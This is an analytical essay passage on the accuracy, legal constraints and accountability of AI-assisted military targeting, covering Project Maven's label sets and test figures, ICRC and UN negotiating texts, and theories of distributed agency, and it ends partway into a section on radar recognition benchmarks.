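The label set can include legal or political conclusions that look like descriptions. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) reports that Project Maven's annotators sorted their first images into 38 categories, one of which was "ISIS pickup truck". A drone's camera cannot show that a truck belongs to the Islamic State, so annotators presumably inferred this from a flag, a mounted gun or the place where the drone filmed. A classifier trained on their labels may rely on any feature those images share, such as the truck's colour or the type of road, and could then give a farmer's pickup the same label. An analyst who sees "ISIS pickup truck" with a score of 0.9 might easily mistake it for intelligence about who owns the truck.

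The annotators' answers become the ground truth, the answers that engineers treat as correct when they train or test a classifier. Suppose three annotators look at 1,000 pictures of long vehicles under tarpaulins. In 200 of them, two annotators choose "launcher" and one chooses "lorry". If engineers keep only the majority answer, all 200 are labelled "launcher" and the disagreement is lost. Suppose also that the lone annotator was right half the time and that every other label is correct. A classifier that reproduced all the labels would score 100% when tested against them, although it would be wrong about 100 vehicles. Engineers can reduce this problem by storing the split vote and training the classifier to give such vehicles a middling score, but this does not help if a tarpaulin misled all three annotators, because the wrong label is then unanimous.

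People also mislabel images when no software is involved. Suchman cites an aerial picture that Israel's lawyers showed to the International Court of Justice with a building marked "hospital". The research group Forensic Architecture found that the building was residential and outside the hospital grounds.

Robert Work, who announced Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that most unintended attacks result from misidentified targets and that there was a moral duty to pursue the hypothesis, then unproven, that AI would reduce them. Suchman replies that claims about precision confuse how accurately a weapon hits an object with whether that object was a legitimate target. On this view, a classifier reproduces its annotators' categories, good or bad. This seems right for a label like "ISIS pickup truck", but it weakens Work's case less for a label like "tank", since annotators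 can usually check the picture against what tanks look like.

### Doubt and the threshold

No treaty specifies how confident a match must be. In practice, whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt is acceptable, whether or not they think of it as a legal decision. A classifier's score reflects doubt only between the labels on its list, so the presumption of civilian status can't be reduced to a very high threshold, such as 0.99. A vehicle can score 0.99 for "military lorry" even though fleeing villagers took it from an abandoned depot that morning, because no label covers that possibility.

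How a belief came about matters too. Devitt, a philosopher who works on autonomous systems, describes a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians walking past the building she is about to shell. An adversary has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there anyway. Her belief is true and she has good reason to hold it, yet she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, and many of them deny that such a belief is knowledge. Two scores of 0.95 can differ in a similar way if one comes from several independent sensors and the other from a single feed that an enemy could fake.

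The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce these assessments to formulas or numerical values in a target profile. When there is doubt, someone has to judge whether there are enough indicators to justify an attack in the circumstances at the time, and the answer may depend on whether there is time for a second look. A sceptic could reply that soldiers also act on rough probabilities, which they rarely state and nobody can audit.

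The ICRC's argument is stronger for permission to attack than for orders to hold fire. Designers can program a weapon to stop when they know its evidence is poor. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally identifies targets through its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses its communications, its camera alone may not provide enough justification, and it may have to withdraw. This rule depends on the kinds of evidence available and needs no score, but it covers only the kinds of doubt its designers anticipated.

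### No-strike lists, areas and hours

A no-strike list records hospitals, schools, places of worship and other sites that forces must not attack. Staff have to find each site, enter the right coordinates and update the entry when, for example, a clinic moves. Software can then block or flag attacks on listed sites. But a protected site may be missing because nobody has recorded it, so a site's absence from the list is not evidence that it is a lawful target. A list of fixed sites also does not protect civilians who are travelling, such as a family on the road.

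Limits on area and time reduce how many civilians a weapon encounters. Suppose a ground vehicle that can fire repeatedly monitors a road on which 50 civilian vehicles pass each hour, and its false positive rate is 2%, as in the earlier example. On average it will wrongly attack one civilian vehicle an hour. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, in the first hour and over 99% within six hours. If the commander activates it for only ten minutes, about eight civilian vehicles pass and the chance falls to 15%. Closing the road to civilians would reduce the risk much further without changing the classifier.

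The ICRC reads the law as requiring a commander to assess every possible strike before activation, over the whole area and period of use, and to allow for foreseeable changes. It considers that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can judge whether the attack is lawful, but it acknowledges that views differ. It would also class an attack as indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. On this reading, it would be unlawful to use the weapon on the busy road, even though its classifier correctly identifies 98% of civilian vehicles.

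The group Article 36 warns that when an area is cleared, people who stay behind may have to prove that they are not targets, even though the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. An old man who cannot leave his farm is still a civilian after the evacuation deadline.

### What current texts require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon must test the weapons under realistic conditions. The weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or obtain further input from an operator. Senior officials must also approve many new autonomous weapons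 before development and again before fielding.

The ICRC wants binding rules that limit what autonomous weapons may attack, confine them to places without civilians or civilian objects, and require human supervision. It argues that these rules largely match current practice, in which militaries mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, with an operator who can intervene. The exception is mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons and which armies have used far less carefully.

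The UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. They should also reduce bias in data sets, the draft's closest provision to regulating annotators. A restriction to "military objects" within a defined perimeter was no longer in the text by July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a limit to objects that are military by nature. It explained the limit with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to carrying civilians before the strike.

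The text the group adopted on 4 September requires "control and human judgment", but states disagree about what this adds. Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said states should decide the forms of control for themselves. Another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

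Support for a treaty had grown during the year. In the March session, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Before the November review conference, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but did not reach consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

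The conference instead agreed on a two-year mandate under which the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). So in late 2026, autonomous weapons are subject to the existing law of armed conflict and to national policies such as the Pentagon's directive, but not to any treaty written for them.

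### Suppliers

Companies make some of these choices too. They may select the training images, design the screen that shows the system's confidence or set the default threshold. A supplier can also refuse certain uses. Anthropic kept its restriction on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon, which wanted to be free to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, designated it a supply-chain risk. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people.

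The dispute was partly about who decides whether a machine is reliable enough. The Pentagon answers for its operations and can test a weapon in conditions that a supplier may never see. A supplier may know more about how its model fails, but it has no democratic mandate to set military policy. Anthropic's refusal covered only its own model, and the Pentagon could turn to competitors. The restriction also allowed decision support, so the model could still influence the choice of target. For example, a person could approve a strike based on what the model had written about a convoy.

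Commercial secrecy can weaken the other advance choices. The ICRC argues that commanders must understand a weapon's sensors and the definition of its target profile, including how weather or enemy deception might affect them. But Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the UN text should require states to share source code or training data with one another. A commander who buys a weapon from a foreign company could easily be refused the same information, and would then have to rely on the supplier's assurance about which civilian lorries the weapon might mistake for launchers.

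### Control, or a decision made too early?

One view is that advance choices are a real form of control. Devitt imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the archer's chosen path, so that it carries out the archer's intention although nobody steers it in flight. She suggests that a weapon with newer information might serve that intention better, for example by turning away when a child walks into the targeted building. Advance choices also have a practical advantage over decisions made under fire, because lawyers and engineers have time to examine and test them.

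But an archer picks the arrow's target. An autonomous weapon acts on a person's intention to hit a class of objects, and it may hit a particular lorry that nobody has considered. The group Article 36 argues that this erodes the connection between a person's intention and the harm to another person. It says commanders have a duty to keep exercising discretion and may spare someone who fits the description of a lawful target, as the snipers spared the girl. An algorithm fixes that decision before anyone has seen the person.

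The disagreement is sharpest over facts that can change after activation. When a ship's gun fires at missiles over open sea, little is likely to change the commander's judgement in the few seconds before impact, so a decision about the class is nearly as good as one about each missile. A man with a rifle can be wounded or surrender within seconds, and the requirement to call off an attack once a mistake becomes apparent has little effect if nobody is watching. The pipe lorry falls between these cases. A commander could responsibly decide in advance to attack launchers on a closed military road, but on a public road at dusk the same decision would leave the most important question, whether this vehicle is a launcher, to the classifier.

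## Theories of what the data describe and who acts

Theorists disagree about what happens when a classifier labels a picture of the pipe lorry "launcher, 0.62". Some say the software has made a guess, in this case a wrong one, about something already on the road. Others say that the people who chose the labels and the software that applied them have together made the lorry into a target. Theorists also disagree about who acts. Some hold that the machine shares in the decision, and others that only people decide, however much they leave to software.

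Both disputes are partly about words, but they affect how people should respond to mistakes. Better sensors and more data are the natural remedy if targets already exist and only need to be found, but more data may only produce more false matches if the categories are at fault.

### Finding what is already there

The nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote that a fog of uncertainty covers three quarters of the things on which action in war depends. American officers have long hoped to clear it with sensors and computers. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, Suchman recalls that General William Westmoreland predicted in 1969 that within ten years an automated battlefield would let forces destroy anything they located. The attempt to build one along the Ho Chi Minh trail in Vietnam failed.

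The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress in 2021, held a modern version of this hope. *Transcending the fog of war?* (Huelss, 2024) quotes the commission's claim that machines which perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than people bring an advantage in any field. The commission also wrote that "humans cannot be everywhere at once, but software can". The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, made public in 2022, applies the idea by linking sensors across the armed forces and letting machines extract and process the sensor data directly.

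A good argument for this view is that a tank is in the wood whether or not a drone has filmed it. A real tank's heat, radar echo and engine noise will tend to be consistent with each other, while some of a decoy's probably won't be. Software can also examine video that a tired analyst would miss. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, wanted to spare people from staring at a screen "for 11 hours at a time". Faster processing also leaves less time for a launcher to drive off and a bus to take its place.

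The argument holds only if the extra data are relevant to the question, though they need not be perfect. Huelss describes a case where they may not have been relevant. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, applied machine learning to mobile-phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers. According to leaked files, the person with the most suspicious profile was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders.

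Suppose that a courier and a journalist who covers al-Qaeda visit the same towns and call the same people equally often. Each trip or call in a man's phone records is then equally likely whether he is the courier or the journalist, so no number of them changes the odds that he is one rather than the other. A year of records would describe his movements far more exactly than a month's, but would be no better for telling which he was. Only a different kind of data, such as what he did at meetings, could distinguish the two.

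### Classification as a way of making targets

Suchman's objection concerns an earlier step and draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out*, which argues that classification systems help to produce the objects and differences they describe. Anyone who puts something in a category asserts that it is similar enough to the other members for the purpose at hand. In Suchman's account, military writers treat data as signals that the world simply gives off. They leave out what surveillance can and cannot detect, how somebody translates a signal into "actionable intelligence", and how often that translation relies on guilt by association.

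Suchman also doubts that automated systems can improve on the practices of knowledge that went into them, since a classifier tends to reproduce its annotators' answers. This is too strong as a general claim. If three annotators each label 80% of pictures correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority answer is right for about 90% of pictures (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). A classifier that learned the majority answers well could be more accurate than any of the annotators. But voting cannot remove a mistake that all three make, such as assuming that men who gather at night are fighters, and Suchman is mainly concerned with such shared assumptions.

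Huelss uses the word "de-visualisation" for a shift in which people look less, algorithms filter out more, and opponents learn to deceive the algorithms. He asks how far the algorithmic representation now produces the image, rather than the reverse. A map with clean icons and straight lines gives an operator little reason to doubt it, even though no one could ever see the phone signals behind an icon.

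This is a fair warning about screens, but some of his evidence supports a different conclusion. Researchers at MIT changed the surface texture of a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier assigned it to any category they chose. This refutes the promise of perfect sight, but it does not show that classifiers make the things they classify, because the object remained a model turtle whatever the classifier's output. Human viewers were not always more reliable either, since, as Huelss notes, much drone footage is of remarkably low definition.

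The boldest version comes from Downey (2025), who argues in *The alibi of AI* that Israel's targeting systems in Gaza generate targets rather than identify them. Software that searches past data for patterns of threat can nearly always find another one, so an army that wants more targets will get them. Downey quotes an account of the May 2021 war in Gaza, in which a special centre supplied new targets so that the military could fight for as long as it needed to. He also asks whether a political belief in permanent threat has entered the algorithms' internal settings. His evidence does not settle this, because the same growth in targets would occur without such a belief in the settings if a commander demanded more names and an officer lowered the threshold.

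### Three meanings of "construct"

Much of this disagreement arises because "construct" covers three different activities. People select what to record, sort the records into categories, and act on a label in ways that change the world, or the record of it, so that the label later appears to have been correct.

Selection can leave a tank out of the operational picture, because a camera can't film a tank inside a barn and some radars filter out anything that stands still. A patrol that opens the barn door will still find the tank, but it can't check so easily whether a man belongs to an armed group. Suchman reports that Israeli surveillance in the occupied Palestinian territories collects phone signals, face scans at checkpoints, aerial images and messages that contain certain names or keywords. Because suspicion has to be based on traces like these, selection can determine who comes under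 suspicion. A fighter who never carries a phone may have little data on file, while a cousin who uses his phone often has much more and may be suspected without being a fighter.

Sorting matters little for tanks, because a tank's armour and gun serve a function, and people with quite different purposes will draw the boundary of the category in nearly the same place, though they may argue about a burnt-out hull or an armoured ambulance. "Fighter" has no such physical boundary. It could include a policeman who works for an armed group that also governs, a man who left the group five years ago, or a driver who delivers its food. One man who worked with Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as suspected militants, told the journalist Yuval Abraham, whom Downey quotes, that the number of people it marked "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Under a broader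 definition, the system began to mark civil defence workers and police officers.

Broadening the definition of an operative differs from lowering the threshold, though Downey treats them as the same. A lower threshold means accepting weaker evidence that someone fits the definition, so the additional flags are less reliable, but the same people fit it as before. A broader definition changes which flags count as correct. Suppose a system flags 100 men, of whom 40 belong to an armed wing and 60 to the police. With the same data, software and men, its precision is 40% if "operative" means only the armed wing and 100% if it also includes the police.

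One definition may still be better than the other. Whether a civilian can lawfully be targeted still depends on whether he is directly participating in the fighting, however the software classifies him. If a label settled who was a fighter, nobody could object that the label was wrong. Suchman also relies on facts about what people did, since she contrasts the military's ground truth with "truths on the ground".

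After a strike on a tank or a rocket launcher, the wreckage usually still shows whether the label was right. It is harder to check the label of someone killed in a strike, because he can't explain what he was doing and whoever fills in the report may have little to go on except the label. If forces kill 100 men whom a system flagged as fighters, 60 of them correctly, and staff record every man as a fighter because nobody has looked for contrary evidence, the system's recorded precision will be 100% instead of 60%. If engineers then train the next version on that record, it will treat the other 40 men as examples of fighters and give higher scores to people who resemble them.

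This example is invented, but militaries do keep poor records of whom they have killed. Azmat Khan of the *New York Times* and her team analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018, and she spent five years investigating on the ground. According to Suchman's summary of her findings, the military had failed to detect civilians or to investigate on the spot, and death rates were far higher than the official numbers. The findings show that a record can be very wrong when nobody checks it, but not that staff counted the missing civilians as fighters or that anyone trained software on the results.

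The claim that processing makes targets is weak for tanks in all three senses. For suspected fighters, it is strong about sorting and plausible, though less well documented, about the record. The terms "accuracy" and "error" are usually adequate for an autonomous weapon that attacks only radars or tanks. If a weapon attacked people who matched a profile, a very high test score could show only that its classifications matched the judgement of whoever wrote the definition. The weapon would also have no reviewer to object that a particular man was a policeman, and if it destroyed itself and its camera in the attack, there might be no picture to correct the record with.

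### Deciding together

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025), a professor of international relations, argues that people and machines produce a targeting decision together and that it cannot be assigned to one of them alone. This view is called distributed agency. Bode defines agency as the ability to make choices and act, and takes from the sociology of technology the idea that it lies in the relations between people and machines and not in either of them separately. She disputes the assumption, common in military plans, that machines do what they are good at and people do the rest. Engineers have found that when a machine takes over a task that people do badly, new weaknesses appear. For example, people may be left to watch a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong, which they do poorly.

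On this view, nobody can work out the joint decision by adding what the person would have decided alone to what the machine would have calculated alone. An analyst looking at raw video might have noticed children by the farmhouse, but when the video shows a yellow box round the lorry, she studies the lorry instead. The view does not require machines to have wills of their own. Bode points out that a machine's behaviour already reflects the choices of its designers and of the people who labelled its data.

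Bode places different ways of working on a spectrum from human to machine. An analyst who begins with her own question and uses software to search the footage would be near the human end. An air-defence gun crew with a few seconds to authorise or stop an attack would be near the machine end. Time pressure, too much data and automation bias all push practice in that direction. Courts and the public will still look for a person to blame, who may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", held responsible for a process he hardly influenced.

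However, the spectrum has no unit of measurement. Bode urges militaries to map where their practices lie on it but does not say how they would tell that a practice had moved. Without such a unit, nearly everything counts as distributed, including a sniper with a telescopic sight.

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, applies a similar idea to the demand that people keep control. Most definitions of such control say that an operator should understand the target and the weapon, that the weapon should be predictable, and that there should be time to intervene. Schwarz argues that these definitions rest on an instrumental view of technology, which treats a weapon as a neutral tool and assumes its user remains in charge. She grants that this view is reasonable for a rifle, but she sees an AI-enabled weapon as a network of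 sensors, data, software and people, including the operator, in which each part affects what the others do. The machine works too fast for the operator, and in ways that even its engineers may be unable to follow. In her view, this gradually removes the opportunity for anyone to make a moral judgement.

The US Army's ATLAS programme for ground vehicles aimed to let crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. The software lists "objects of interest" but does not determine whether any of them is hostile, and the gunner chooses the target. An Army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. On the instrumental view, the gunner decides. On Schwarz's view, the list has already settled what the gunner will think about, and the speed leaves little room for anything else. Both views fit the system as its makers describe it. Choosing between them would require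 knowing how often gunners reject the list or look beyond it.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whom Downey cites as dissenters, reach the opposite conclusion. They distinguish prediction, which machines can do, from judgement about goals, which machines cannot do. On this account, more AI makes people more important. In the rule for setting a threshold, for example, the machine supplies the probability p and people supply the losses for the two kinds of mistake. This is a good answer to the claim that machines take over everything, but it works best for labels like "tank". With the label "fighter", somebody had to decide whether policemen count before the software could estimate p, so p already includes part of the judgement.

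### The argument about language-model agents

Davidovic makes a more specific case against using language-model agents for data fusion, attributing four features to them. They take initiative, deciding for themselves when to consult a person. They interpret data. For example, if a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel fits neither, an agent may conclude that the mismatch is itself significant. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and rearrange these when circumstances change. They also remember, so an agent may raise its estimate of a threat because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush.

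Her argument can be set out in steps:

1. Human judgement does its job in an attack only if it forms a key part of the explanation, and of the justification, for why forces struck this target.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis are among the main things that explain why forces strike one target and not another.
3. When a language-model agent does this work, the agent settles what to look for, what the evidence means and when to consult a person.
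4. People who no longer settle these things contribute too little to explain the result.
5. So an attack that relies on such agents for fusion and analysis lacks the human judgement that the UN group's drafts and similar texts call for. If ethical use requires that judgement, militaries cannot justify using the agents in this way.

In the first step, she uses "explanation" to mean only what people would mention first if asked why things turned out as they did.

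Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that they need not decide at every step, but replies that at some point their judgement is too far removed from the agent's actions. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals and changes its plans from memory may do things that neither the developer's intention nor the commander's would explain. She takes seriously the proposal that people monitor the agent as it works, but thinks that no one could follow so many decisions in real time without another AI tool, which would itself have to do some interpreting. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise that tool.

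Davidovic argues that a person who approves a strike by reasoning over evidence that an agent has selected does not supply the judgement that matters. In a comparable case, a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect resembles someone seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. Although she signed the papers, the officer's omission explains the mistake.

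The fourth step is the weakest. Davidovic says that displacing people in this sense simply means making their judgement insignificant, so the step is true by definition and the argument depends on whether agents really displace people so completely. Her examples are hypothetical, and displacement comes in degrees. An agent that decides that two speed readings belong to one lorry has taken over much less than one that decides that the lorry is hostile. She also names the intentions behind a mission as one of the two main causes of a strike. She adds that the agent would process those too, but an agent can process an order without replacing it. If a commander asks which lorry carries a hostage, the request still explains why the agent compared lorries.

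The comparison with the prosecutor also has a gap, because a prosecutor can ask to see the whole file. If an analyst could open the original video and the reports the agent had discarded, and had time to do so, her approval might be a real decision. Davidovic could reply that militaries buy the agent for its speed. That is a strong point about how militaries will probably use these systems, but it does not follow from the four features.

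Bode suggests that a larger role for machines may be less troubling in data processing than in nominating targets, but Davidovic holds that the decision is made during the processing. Davidovic seems to be right about cases like the discarded alibi, in which nobody later sees what is missing, and Bode about routine work whose results a person can check.

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She instead recommends that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it has no real effect, develop new tests, keep some of an agent's rules outside the language model's control, and limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Her test also has the odd consequence that an autonomous weapon could involve more human judgement than a strike that a person approved. A commander who sends a munition against tanks on a closed military road can explain why it hit a tank,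 while an officer who approves a strike based on an agent's summary may be unable to explain why a particular house was on the list.

### Only people answer for it

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects the idea that software could take on authority. He writes about language models in general, not about weapons. He argues that committing oneself to a claim means holding a position among others who can challenge it, demand reasons and impose sanctions, and that a language model holds no such position. It produces sentences, but only people are accountable and judge whether the sentences are correct, and the sentences have practical standing only if people take them up. He considers this limit structural and thinks greater capability would not change it, although he leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

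On this view, an agent's phrase "hostile convoy" becomes a reason to attack only when people treat it as one. When a weapon attacks without further approval, it carries out an attack that the people who activated it authorised in advance. Davidovic defines authority partly as a right to make morally important choices. If Fenoglio is correct, that right cannot move to a machine, so nothing has replaced the people who stopped exercising it. That would make Davidovic's worry more serious.

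But who is accountable for an act is a separate question from what explains it. A dog's owner is accountable for its bite, even though the dog's temper and training explain whom it bit. Fenoglio's argument is about accountability, so it doesn't refute the claim that a machine's processing can determine which lorry is attacked. It also doesn't establish which person should be accountable, so the operator in the crumple zone could still be blamed.

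His third condition does not fit autonomous weapons well. A missile that dives at a target based on its own classifier's output gives that output a practical effect before anyone has read it. One could say that the commander took up the output in advance by activating the weapon. In that case she accepted a class of outputs without seeing them, and nobody can judge any of them correct or incorrect until after the explosion.

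### What evidence could check

If processing reveals targets, different label sets should produce much the same targets from the same data, and the results should become more similar as the data improve. To test this, two teams could each train a classifier on the same recordings, using their own labels and annotators, and list the 100 most suspicious vehicles and the 100 most suspicious people. If the teams' lists shared 95 vehicles but only 30 people, that would support the claim that sorting matters far more for fighters than for tanks. Each team would have to train its classifier more than once, because two runs with identical labels also differ a little. If the lists of people did not become more similar when both teams received more data, the teams' different definitions would be the likely cause.

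Bode and Schwarz would expect reviewers to overturn few machine outputs, and fewer still under time pressure, even when the outputs are wrong. Counting rejections can't test this, because reviewers may also approve nearly everything when the machine is nearly always right. Testers would have to insert errors on purpose. If 20 of 200 nominations are false, reviewers who reject 18 of the 20 are clearly contributing to the decision, while reviewers who reject two are not, at least on this task. Davidovic's argument also implies that people who receive only an agent's summary will catch fewer errors than people who can see the original data. If they caught just as many, her fourth step would fail for that system. Commanders of an autonomous weapon have no nomination to reject, so the nearest equivalent is how often they call the weapon back or decline to activate it.

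Inquiries into mistaken strikes could test whether an error can be traced to one decision. Suppose a missile hits the pipe lorry. An annotator had labelled long loads under tarpaulins as launchers, an officer had lowered the threshold that week, a commander had chosen a public road, and an analyst had approved the nomination in ten seconds. Changing any one of these decisions might have saved the driver, so each of the four people can blame the other three. If agency is distributed, inquiries should often find this pattern. If the instrumental view is right, they should usually find someone who had both the information and the time to decide otherwise. Neither result would refute Fenoglio's claim about accountability, which does not depend on what explains the error. If an AI agent had combined the data, investigators would also need a record of what it discarded and why. Running it again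 might not help, because a language model can give a different answer to the same question.

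## Tests of how well machines recognise targets

Testers measure how often a classifier would mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher by showing it pictures whose contents they know and counting its errors. The count is reliable for those pictures, but published results suggest that it can change drastically with the radar's angle or the ground the vehicles stand on.

### How a test works

Engineers start with a labelled dataset, usually thousands of pictures, each with the correct answer attached. They train the classifier on one part and hold back the rest for testing, because software can do well on pictures it trained on by memorising them. Suppose the held-back part shows 100 launchers and 900 lorries, and the software flags 90 of the launchers and 45 of the lorries. It has flagged 90% of the launchers (its sensitivity) and 5% of the lorries (its false positive rate), and 90 of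 its 135 flags, or 67%, are correct (its precision). Its accuracy, the share of all pictures it sorts correctly, is 94.5%, but software that labelled every picture "lorry" would have an accuracy of 90%.

The 67% applies only to this mix of pictures, not to a road where one vehicle in 200 is military.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that software is reliable. In a test with 20 launchers, software that misses 14% of launchers on average will still find all 20 about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 pictures of non-targets and no false alarms. The test pictures also have to differ from the training pictures. If an engineer splits the frames of a video at random between the training and test sets, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and the score mostly measures memorisation.

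A score can also leave out things that matter to users. Manson told Tech Policy Press that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia judged each video frame separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. An accuracy of 80% across frames could mean a steady box around four vehicles in five or a flickering box around all of them.

### Maven's published figures

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system, the Pentagon's data on Maven, are now mainly of historical interest. Bloomberg published them in 2024, and Air Force Times summarises them as roughly 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts, with the software falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures cover only the task of identifying a tank in various kinds of imagery, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's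 battlefields*.

Accounts differ on what the bad conditions were. The Kyiv Independent mentions snow. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* mentions desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Snow seems more likely, because *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that the training data emphasised deserts and that the software did worse elsewhere.

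"Identifies a tank 60% of the time" seems to describe sensitivity, the share of real tanks that the software recognises. If so, the comparison with analysts leaves out false alarms, and the software could miss more tanks than people do while also flagging more lorries as tanks. The comparison also depends on how long the analysts had for each picture, which these accounts do not give. Even so, the figures count against what a member of the Maven team told Manson about attacks on friendly forces: "The machine can't be worse than a human" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

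Manson's book has since added more figures, which also describe older versions. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that the models' success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble recognising Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

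The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has started an accreditation scheme with common criteria for judging such models. These criteria would make scores easier to compare, provided the tests include places and seasons missing from the training data.

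### Learning the background

The drop in the Philippines suggests that the models had learned something about the ground as well as the people. Research on radar pictures shows how this can happen. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path, and it works at night and in any weather. The standard benchmark, according to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), is MSTAR, a public dataset that the US military released in the late 1990s. *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) describes its ten types of target, which include tanks, armoured vehicles, a howitzer and a bulldozer. The 2020 survey also points out weaknesses in the dataset.

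Neural networks now label about 99% of MSTAR's test pictures correctly. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods owed their high scores to the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test pictures. If each type of vehicle stands on its own patch of grass, software can identify the patch and ignore the vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that the standard test fails to expose this because the backgrounds of the two sets are correlated, and a network that relies on the ground therefore loses hardly any accuracy.

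Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect with a modern network. He trained and tested it on whole pictures, on pictures with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on pictures that showed only the square. He did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset designed to be harder, which has 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. It has an official test in which the network trains on simple scenes, such as bare soil, and then labels vehicles in cluttered ones, such as a factory site.

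| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Only the square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing at random | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, with the vehicle removed from the pictures, the network still named the right vehicle in almost three out of four. On ATRNet-STAR, the ground helped the network in familiar scenes, but in new scenes the network did better with most of the ground hidden. A larger model, first trained on about 180,000 radar pictures, relied on the background even more. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed and 99.1% on whole pictures, the same whole-picture score as the smaller network.

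The third row probably understates how much the ground matters. The square had to fit every vehicle, and on ATRNet-STAR a typical vehicle filled only about a third of it, so the network's input still included a good deal of ground. The test on familiar scenes may also be too easy, because its designers split the pictures at random, and Shaya warns that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. These results come from one preprint and only two main models, but earlier studies of MSTAR suggest the same. In one, removing the ground cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%.

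The background of a picture can help software recognise a target, as it helps analysts, because a launcher is more likely to be on a track near an army base than in a supermarket car park. But a classifier can also learn to rely on a coincidence in its training pictures, such as a dirt track under most of the launchers. An analyst might notice the pattern after a few such mistakes, but nobody can observe repeated mistakes by a munition that destroys itself in its first attack.

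### New angles and missing vehicles

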